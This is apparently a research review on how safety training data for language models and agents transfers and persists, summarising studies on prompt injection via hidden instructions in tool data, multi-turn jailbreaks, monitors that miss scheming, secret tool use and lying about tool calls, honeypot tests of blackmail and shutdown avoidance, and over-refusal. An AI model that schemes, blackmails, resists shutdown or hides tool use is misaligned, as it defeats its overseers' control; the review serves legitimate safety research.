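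In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence that safety training can transfer to new agentic environments. They had language models write working simulations of services with tools, then hid malicious instructions in the data an agent would read. They trained an agent in 60 of these environments and tested it in 28 others. The agent first learned by imitating successful runs without attacks. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for finishing the user's task and penalised it for following the hidden instructions.

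The table shows the results on the 28 new environments and on AgentDojo, a separate test that other researchers had built.

| Model and training | New environments: tasks completed | New environments: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 38.2% | 25.1% | 30.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT only | 67.3% | 29.9% | 37.9% | 14.7% |
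| Qwen3-4B, full training | 70.7% | 22.8% | 41.7% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 67.6% | 36.1% | 43.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT only | 74.2% | 22.5% | 45.8% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, full training | 75.9% | 18.1% | 52.1% | 18.3% |

Full training improved both skill and safety on both tests, but the smaller model's skill transferred to the new environments much better than its safety did. SFT raised its task completion by 29 points but also made attacks slightly more successful, and after full training the attack success rate was only 2.3 points lower than the original model's. This comparison probably understates the improvement in safety, because the original model may have resisted some attacks only because it was too weak to carry them out. The larger model became more capable and much safer.

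Mou, Yang and colleagues didn't vary the number of environments, so it's unclear whether 60 worked better than 10 would have with the same number of examples. Their success does suggest that a developer can cover many agentic settings without building each one by hand. But all the attacks were hidden instructions, so the results provide little evidence about agents that damage something while following an honest request.

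#### Whether skill also needs variety

Skill does not automatically transfer to new tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training an agent with RL in one domain greatly improved its performance there but often lowered it in others. A developer therefore needs varied capability data too.

*EnvFactory* (2026) trained three Qwen3 models on 50, 75 or 85 environments. More environments led to better results on unfamiliar tool-use tasks. The gain from 50 to 75 was larger than the gain from 75 to 85, which the researchers interpret as diminishing returns. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so one would expect a larger gain from the first even without diminishing returns. The number of training tasks probably also grew with the number of environments.

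Slutzky and colleagues' control-theory argument implies that a similar curve for safety should take longer to level off. Testing this would require plotting both curves for the same environments, which neither *EnvFactory* nor *ToolHazard* does.

### Longer conversations

A model that refuses a harmful request may still comply when the user spreads it over several turns. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that take both images and text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.2 for safety on single-turn tests and only 24.7 on multi-turn tests.

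The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on 12,934 conversations of up to ten turns, then trained it with RL on 2,000 more. In the RL stage, another model adapted each new attack to Qwen's latest answers. The reward depended on the worst turn as well as the average, so several good answers could not fully make up for a harmful one. Afterwards, Qwen scored 87.9 on the single-turn tests and 64.9 on the multi-turn tests, and its answers were more helpful on both.

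The improvement on single-turn tests suggests that adding a harder format needn't weaken safety in an easier one. SFT alone on the multi-turn data raised the single-turn score to 83.6, compared with 77.1 for training with SPA-VL, a collection of 100,788 single-turn examples. The two datasets are much closer in size than their example counts suggest. The multi-turn set has about an eighth as many examples, but its conversations average 6.23 turns, which makes about 80,600 turns in total. The training methods and the way the researchers wrote the responses also differed, so we can't credit the multi-turn format with the whole difference in scores.

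General conversational skill has a similar gap, which a small amount of data can narrow. In *TurnWise* (2026), models improved on multi-turn conversations even when such conversations made up less than 5% of the preference data, and adding more helped further. If the same holds for safety, developers could extend safe behaviour to longer conversations with fairly little additional data. However, *TurnWise* measured general quality and did not include users deliberately working towards a harmful answer.

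### From one language to another

Models often behave less safely when a user switches from English to a language with little training data. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that safety training mainly helps in languages common in pretraining. It also cites evidence that adding new languages during fine-tuning can disrupt safe behaviour the model had already learned.

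How well safe behaviour carries over to other languages varies a lot between models. *How I Aligned Your Model* compared harmful requests in English with translations into many other languages. Olmo 3.1 32B complied with none of the English requests but with 13.7% of the translated ones. Llama 3.3 70B complied more often in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%), and Qwen3.5 27B stayed at or below 0.5% in both. A safety score in English therefore doesn't predict how a model will behave in other languages, though poor transfer isn't inevitable.

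*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers a possible explanation for unsafe answers in low-resource languages. In the models it examined, harmful prompts in these languages were only weakly connected to the internal patterns that represent harm in English. The study found a correlation, so the weak connection may not cause the unsafe answers.

*How I Aligned Your Model* tries to close the gap by generating data in 44 languages. It replaces the harmful words in English prompts with labelled blanks, translates the resulting templates, and fills the blanks with new terms, including local groups and events. Filling the same blanks with harmless terms produces matching requests that a model should answer. This method turned 2,500 English prompts into about 1.8 million. Training on such data improved resistance to attacks and reduced over-refusal across languages.

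Most of that expansion consists of the same requests in new languages and wordings, so it resembles NVIDIA's translation of its safety data more than an expansion into new tasks. But local terms add information that translation can't, since a model may recognise a famous extremist group but not a regional one.

Better training methods can sometimes replace wider coverage. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) trained models on four languages, tested them on ten, and found that the choice of method made a large difference. Existing methods left safety weak in Swahili and Javanese, while a method that transfers the model's own safe behaviour from well-supported languages improved safety in languages missing from the training set.

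*CultureGuard* (2025) varied the number of languages used to train a safety classifier, which labels text as safe or unsafe. It trained versions on two to twelve languages and tested each in twenty. Performance improved a lot from two languages to four, and less as more were added. The total amount of data presumably grew with each language, so some of the early gain may have come from having more data. Still, the classifier did about as well in languages it hadn't been trained on as in those it had, which suggests that developers don't need safety data in every language.

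### Variety in classifiers

The most careful test of variety across kinds of misconduct also used classifiers. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark called MOOD. They trained classifiers on 85,164 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure, then tested whether the classifiers could recognise those failures. They set each classifier to flag only 1% of safe conversations similar to those in its training data.

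The table shows how many bad conversations a classifier based on Gemma 2 9B caught.

| Kind of failure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Harmful conversations like the training data | 90.8% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme flattery and agreement | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% |
| Scheming | 37.1% |
| Using tools secretly | 2.8% |
| Lying about missing tools or failed tool calls | 0.6% |
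| Writing insecure code | 0.0% |

The classifier apparently learned very little about misconduct with tools or code from the training conversations, which fits the pattern in chat models. Feng and colleagues then asked whether adding other kinds of failure to the training data would help with a kind that was still missing.

One study trained seven classifiers, each on the original data plus examples of a different kind of failure. To test recognition of scheming, for example, it took the six classifiers with no scheming in their training data and counted every case that at least one of them caught. It then compared these cases with those caught by a single classifier trained on all six other kinds together. If variety teaches something general, the single classifier should catch cases that all six missed.

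More varied safety data helped a great deal with scheming and secret tool use, but brought little or no benefit for most of the other failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on varied data alone to handle unexpected failures.

The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of variety. Each of the six classifiers could wrongly flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so together they could flag up to 6%, while the single classifier had to stay at 1%. But the single classifier trained on more data than any of the six, so its gains could come partly from the amount of data.

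#### Why the results may not apply to a model's behaviour

Feng and colleagues tested classifiers partly because they think monitoring a model is much easier than correcting it. They also needed to control the training data, since existing models have already learned from huge safety datasets and few failures would be new to them. Both reasons are sensible, but testing classifiers doesn't show whether a model's own behaviour would respond to variety in the same way.

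Even the positive results in MOOD might not carry over to agents. A classifier scores a finished conversation, while an agent has to notice a problem as it works and find a safe way to continue. Varied data could also teach a model to recognise scheming without making it less inclined to scheme.

The disappointing results from classifiers might not carry over to language models either. Fine-tuning a language model on narrow data can change how it acts in unrelated situations, as emergent misalignment shows. If safety data works partly by shaping a model's general character, experiments on classifiers will miss that effect, because a classifier only learns to separate two labels.

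### An experiment that would settle the matter

A better test would train models on equal amounts of safety data, vary only one thing, and measure skill and safety on tasks that none of the models had seen. For example, each model could train on 10 million tokens of safety demonstrations, covering 4 kinds of agentic task for one model, 16 for another and 64 for a third. The languages, tools, conversation format and method of writing responses would stay the same.

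With a fixed budget, greater variety leaves less data for each kind of task. The first model would have 2.5 million tokens per kind and the last only about 156,000. The last model might therefore do worse on familiar tasks but better on new ones, so the researchers would need to test both. They should also repeat the comparison with larger and smaller budgets, because the best amount of variety may depend on how much data there is.

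To find out whether safety needs wider coverage than skill does, the researchers would vary the capability data in the same way in a second set of models. They could then divide each score on new tasks by the score on familiar ones. For example, a hypothetical agent that acts safely in 90% of familiar tasks and 45% of new ones has kept half of its safety.

| Kinds of task in training | Skill kept on new tasks | Safety kept on new tasks |
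|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 40% |
| 16 | 88% | 60% |
| 64 | 90% | 85% |

Here skill levels off at about 16 kinds of task while safety keeps improving, so safety demonstrations should cover more kinds of task than capability examples. If the two columns rose together, safety demonstrations wouldn't need this extra variety. If safety stayed at 40% throughout, a developer would do better to improve the explanations in the data, or give the model written rules, than to keep adding kinds of task.

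The safety score would have to count an unnecessary refusal as a failure. Each setting would also need several training runs, because random differences between runs could easily hide an effect as small as the one Anthropic found.

Much of the material for a modest test already exists. *ToolHazard* has 60 training environments, 28 separate test environments and 1,040 training examples. Researchers could compare training on 10 environments with about 104 examples each against training on all 60 with about 17 each. They would need to generate more examples for the 10 environments and adjust the example counts so that both training sets had the same number of tokens.

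## When in training safety data should come, and whether its effect lasts

Safety retention is how much of a model's safe behaviour remains after further training on other data. It ranges from a small fraction to nearly all, and it depends partly on when in training the safety data comes, so a developer has to choose the timing of that data as well as the amount.

A developer can put safety data early, in pretraining or mid-training, on the assumption that a model keeps much of what it learns first and that post-training builds on it. Putting the data at the end, as Microsoft AI partly does with its final light RL stage, assumes that the most recent training has the most influence. No later training can then undo its effect unless a customer fine-tunes the model. A developer can also spread safety data over every stage, on the assumption that other training keeps eroding safety and that regular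 safety training prevents this. That is the most cautious choice, but it takes up room in every batch.

### Rewriting the pretraining data

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, rebuilt the pretraining data for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They scored web text for harmfulness and had a language model rewrite the harmful passages to explain their context and risks. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what happened and why it was wrong. The worst passages became dialogues in which someone turns down a harmful request, and then short articles with a moral lesson. The rewritten text came to more than 100 billion tokens.

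All the models then went through the same post-training, which included ordinary safety examples, and afterwards they all resisted harmful requests well. Differences between them appeared only when the researchers fine-tuned them on school maths problems.

| Pretraining data | Attack success after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
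| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the model less safe, perhaps because it never learned to recognise harm. Each later row of the table adds a new kind of safety data and also increases the total amount, so the table can't show how much of the improvement comes from the moral lessons themselves.

Maini and colleagues also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages during pretraining. When the model later generates text, a search method can discard the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. Attack success after maths fine-tuning fell to 8.4% with tagging in pretraining, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the tags only during instruction tuning. This favours starting early, although tagging in pretraining also exposes the model to far more tagged text.

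The beginning of pretraining may not be the best time to introduce safety data. In a follow-up experiment, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, 2026) trained models on 600 billion tokens and introduced the same kinds of safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens, or after 60%. Until then, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% produced the safest models before and after instruction tuning. After maths fine-tuning, starting at 0% or 20% worked best. Models that used the warning tags to steer their output were safest when the tags had been there from the start.

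A later start means less safety data in total, so the amount of data can't explain why waiting sometimes helped. Waiting also didn't protect general ability. The average score on seven benchmarks was 37.2% for the model given safety data from the start of training and 35.6% for the one first given it 60% of the way through.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

Pretraining text also describes AI systems, many of them fictional and badly behaved. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. For some models, they added machine-written papers, news articles and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

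To test the models, they wrote 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. The misaligned action was something tempting, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not those in the other 1,503.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
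|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The researchers then gave every model the same post-training, based on Olmo 3's SFT and preference data. When a system prompt asked for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model whose earlier training included documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The benefit therefore lasted through more than two million later examples. But those examples included safety data, and the researchers didn't test RL.

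The effect of early training data didn't always last, however. After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, and the model trained on documents about aligned AI became slightly worse. Tice and colleagues suspect a mismatch in content, since Olmo 3's safety data is mostly about harmful requests from users, while their own documents are about how an AI behaves.

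A developer can get most of this benefit without restarting pretraining. Tice and colleagues also took a finished base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from the documents. After post-training, it chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on eleven times as many document tokens spread over its whole training. The documents lowered average scores on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points and did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. Multiple-choice answers are also only a rough guide to how an agent would act.

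### Anthropic's constitution documents and stories

Anthropic's version of this idea, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), continues training a base model on machine-written documents that resemble pretraining text, before any chat training. Kutasov and colleagues used both documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. A large, carefully built set of the two reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

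They also converted the documents into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the same information. Models trained on the documents remembered the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers think models are used to learning facts from documents because they do so in pretraining. Chat data mostly teaches a model how to use what it knows, so a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant invents things.

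Unlike a statement of principles, the stories show a character's reasoning as it makes a decision. Many of them show an AI setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Adding about 12,000 such stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents cut blackmail and other misconduct in honeypot tests by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the psychological themes matter or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work.

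The experimental models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, even though a model could memorise a constitution without acting on it. The learning was still incomplete, since the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

*Safety Mid-Training* cites model spec midtraining, a related method from Anthropic researchers that uses documents derived from a model spec to improve how later alignment training generalises. In both methods, the documents prepare the model for demonstrations but don't replace them. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from SDF, chat data such as the ethical advice, and varied RL environments added to one another.

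#### Following four models through RL

To see whether SDF still mattered after RL, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in Anthropic's small Haiku class:

1. SFT on general chat and agentic data, with a little harmlessness data.
2. SDF on the constitution, then the same SFT.
3. SDF, then high-quality SFT on harmlessness.
4. SDF, then high-quality SFT on questions about the model's values and beliefs.

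They trained all four with RL on environments that reward harmlessness, and tested them during training with honeypots, questions about the constitution and an automated alignment assessment. The advantage from the documents and the better SFT data lasted through RL. The researchers describe combining the two as better than using either alone.

This shows that safety RL doesn't make earlier safety training redundant. It provides little evidence about whether later training erodes its effect, because the RL encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents. A long run of RL on maths and coding, with no reward for harmlessness, would be a much harder test.

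### Mid-training followed by general data

*Safety Mid-Training* comes closer to that test. The researchers trained base versions of Qwen3 on about 200 million tokens of documents and reasoning that the models themselves had generated about safety prompts and ordinary ones. A quarter of the prompts were unsafe. Attack success stayed high when none of the prompts were unsafe, and the model refused far too much when all of them were.

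The researchers then ran SFT on about 10,000 examples in one of three mixes: half safety and half general, all safety, or all general. For comparison, they trained other copies of the base models on data from Maini and colleagues or from Tice and colleagues before the same SFT stage. The table shows attack success for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training before SFT | Balanced SFT | All-safety SFT | All-general SFT |
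|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 9.9% | 13.6% |
| *Safety Pretraining* data | 7.7% | 4.8% | 17.3% |
| *Alignment Pretraining* data | 7.3% | 6.0% | 14.5% |
| Safety mid-training | 5.5% | 4.5% | 7.6% |

The effect of early safety data evidently doesn't always last. Safety mid-training held up well when the SFT data contained no safety examples. But after the same kind of SFT, models trained on the other two datasets were less safe than models with no early safety data, at both 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

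The comparison is a little unfair to the older methods. The researchers added the data to a finished base model, whereas Maini and colleagues had used it throughout pretraining. Tice and colleagues' documents were about an AI's own conduct, but these tests used harmful requests. The SFT examples also differed. The model with no early safety training learned from its own answers, while the other two learned from answers by a model that had been through safety mid-training.

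Another experiment used the same reasoning data at different stages. Attack success was 22.8% when the data was used for SFT and 7.5% when it was used in mid-training. The gap may overstate how much the stage matters, because SFT on a different set of the model's own answers had already lowered attack success to 10.8%.

The researchers also tried RL on 5,000 prompts, either half safety and half general or all general. Without safety prompts, the 4-billion-parameter base model finished 13.2 points less safe than with them, while the mid-trained model finished only 1.4 points less safe. The base model had never had a separate safety stage, so part of its gap is safety it never learned rather than safety it lost. The mid-trained model's gap is more informative, since it suggests that a model with good early training needs much less safety data during RL. But these runs were short, with about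 a twentieth as many prompts as Ai2 used for Olmo 3 Think.

Safety data during RL was still useful after earlier safety training. When half the RL prompts were safety prompts, the mid-trained model finished 5.9 points higher than the base model on safety and 4.0 points higher on general tasks.

### Agents that stayed careful

The experiments so far mostly measure refusals or multiple-choice answers. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied agents whose tasks are mostly legitimate but easy to do carelessly. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of a diabetes drug for a patient without saying how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's records. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the new amount.

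Plaut trained four open models with DPO, first to prefer safer attempts and then to prefer more helpful ones. Half of the 144 tasks supplied the training data and the other half served as the test. The measure of retention was

(safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training alone) ÷ (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone).

Suppose a model scores 1.5 for safety after helpfulness training alone, 2.5 after safety training alone and 2.3 after both. It has kept 0.8 of the 1.0-point gain, or 80%. Models in the experiment kept an average of 84%, both at the standard strength of DPO and at a setting that let them change more. Individual models kept between 64% and slightly more than 100%.

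Later training doesn't always erase the effects of earlier training. Plaut had expected helpfulness training to destroy most of the gain from earlier safety training, but it didn't. When the order was reversed, safety training removed nearly all the gain in helpfulness, leaving 11% of it at one setting and 4% at the other.

However, the safer models were generally less helpful. The agents could have looked up the missing information and then finished the job, but they didn't learn to do so even when Plaut trained them for both safety and helpfulness at once. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. If it was, the 84% is weaker evidence that safety lasts than it seems.

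### Refusals that were easy to overwrite

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found much poorer retention in chat models. They fine-tuned three base models on 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses and 9,000 ordinary instructions, then on 10,000 more ordinary instructions. The safe responses were either stock refusals or explanations of what was wrong with the particular request.

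| Model | Safe responses in training | Harmful answers after safety SFT | After 10,000 ordinary examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Explanations | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | Stock refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral 7B | Explanations | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Explanations | 35.1% | 60.6% |

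The researchers argue that a stock refusal is an outlier among the model's responses because its wording is unlike the model's usual writing and hardly changes from one harmful request to the next. A model can learn such a response quickly, but further training can overwrite it just as easily. An explanation is closer to the model's usual writing and depends on the meaning of the request. The explanations did last better, although every model still became much less safe.

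Starting from a much safer model didn't solve the problem. A version of Mistral trained for safety with DPO gave harmful answers 0.1% of the time before SFT on ordinary instructions and 75.4% of the time afterward.

#### A larger safety share

Zhang and colleagues also varied the safety share of the first SFT stage from 10% to 80% of the examples. A larger share improved safety immediately after training, and improved retention even more. A developer who tests a model only at the end of safety training could therefore underestimate the benefit of a larger share. The larger share also somewhat reduced quality on ordinary instructions.

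The experiment kept the number of safety examples at 1,000 and raised their share by cutting the ordinary examples from 9,000 to 250, which reduced the total from 10,000 to 1,250. It therefore can't show whether the model benefited from a higher proportion of safety examples or from less ordinary training. It also doesn't show what would happen if a developer kept all the ordinary examples and added more safety examples.

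### Harmless data that weakens refusal

The content of later training data isn't always a good guide to its effect. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three finished chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. Training on ordinary instructions barely affected the models' safety. On one standard test, with scores from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help with the harmful request), they still averaged between 1.00 and 1.13.

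Other training data paired harmless requests that the models tended to refuse with helpful answers. After training on these, the averages rose to between 2.1 and 2.8, even though an automated filter had flagged none of the data as harmful. The models had learned to answer these requests, and this carried over to requests they should have refused. The effect was strong only when the data required a large change in behaviour and the model couldn't fit the data by learning a narrow exception.

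This matters for developers trying to reduce over-refusal, because borderline prompts with helpful answers have much the same form. A late training stage that included them without any refusals of harmful requests could undo some of the safety training.

### Why the results differ

Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues appear to disagree about ordinary instructions, which did great damage to safety in one study and almost none in the other. The amount of data may explain much of this difference. Wang and colleagues generally used 1,000 examples, while Zhang and colleagues used 10,000. When Zhang and colleagues tried smaller amounts, safety was fairly stable at first, fell fastest in the middle of the range and then levelled off. The models' earlier safety training may also matter, since the finished chat models had been through their developers' full safety training, while the base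 models had seen only 1,000 safety examples.

Whether the effect lasts probably also depends on how the later data relates to the safety data. In Plaut's experiment, both stages used the same tasks, and asking a sensible question can be helpful as well as safe, so the later stage could still give the model practice in behaving safely. Maths problems don't give it that practice. After Zhang and colleagues trained their Llama model on 7,473 maths problems, the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 67.7% to 34.2%. For the version trained on stock refusals, the share fell from 60.6% to 16.2%.

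The training method differs as well. DPO discourages a model from moving far from its starting point, which in Plaut's second stage was the safety-trained model, while plain SFT does not. Plaut doubts that this is the whole explanation, because the model changed a lot in the first stage despite the same restraint. LoRA can't explain the difference either, because Plaut used it throughout and Zhang and colleagues also used it in the maths experiment, where the model lost about half of its refusals.

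RL's effect seems to depend mostly on what it rewards. Ai2's 32B Think model became considerably safer during RL that had no safety category. When Khursheed and colleagues rewarded harmful answers, models trained on a constitution eventually behaved as badly as the original model. Most capability RL falls between these cases, because it seldom rewards harm openly but may reward an agent that finishes a task carelessly.

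The studies measure different things. Plaut's 84% is relative to a model trained only for helpfulness, while most of the others report how often a model gives harmful answers. An agent that has learned to stop and ask before acting may keep that habit better than a chat model keeps a stock refusal. Nobody has yet measured both in the same models after the same later training.

### What growing capability RL changes

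Suppose a developer uses 100,000 RL prompts, of which 5,000 concern safety. If it expands the run to a million prompts without adding safety data, safety's share falls from 5% to 0.5%. If all the safety prompts come first, the model then trains on 995,000 prompts that don't concern safety. Kutasov and colleagues warn that capability environments are multiplying quickly, and that developers can't assume standard harmlessness data will generalise as well as it used to.

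Early safety training seems worthwhile in this situation, because a few hundred million tokens of mid-training is small compared with a modern pretraining run and can reduce how much the model depends on safety data later. But the evidence comes from small models and short RL runs, so it doesn't justify leaving safety data out of a long RL run.

The number of safety prompts doesn't have to grow in step with the number of capability prompts, because safety prompts that the model already handles safely on every attempt may teach it nothing. A developer could regularly test the model on a varied set of safety tasks and train it more on those it has begun to fail. Adding safety checks to the capability environments would give the model more safety practice without displacing other prompts.

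A final safety stage can fix some of the remaining problems, but it is risky as the only safeguard. Zhang and colleagues' DPO model looked almost perfectly safe until its next round of training. The same risk arises when customers can fine-tune a model, because their training comes after the developer's final stage.

### A test of early, late and continuous spending

A fair test would train several copies of one base model on the same number of safety tokens, given at different stages. One copy would get them all in mid-training, another would get them all after capability RL, and a third would get them in equal parts throughout. A fourth would get half in mid-training and the rest spread over RL. The safety data would cover the same topics and tasks for each of these copies, in a format adapted to each stage. Another copy with no safety data would show how much safety the capability training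 adds or removes by itself.

Researchers would have to run the capability RL at several lengths, for instance 10,000, 100,000 and a million prompts, and measure skill, refusals, careful tool use and honeypot behaviour at regular intervals. A single test at the end would favour safety data placed late in training, because nothing would have had time to erode its effect. Every copy of the model should therefore go through another round of ordinary fine-tuning, of the kind a typical customer would do, before a final test.

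If the copy trained early stayed about as safe after a million prompts as after 10,000, developers could use most of the budget in mid-training. If its safety declined steadily and that of the copy trained throughout did not, developers would have to keep including safety data for as long as capability RL ran. Late training would be the best choice only if it restored safety after the longest run and that safety survived the customer's fine-tuning. The best timing could differ between refusals and careful tool use, in which case a developer would need a separate schedule for each.
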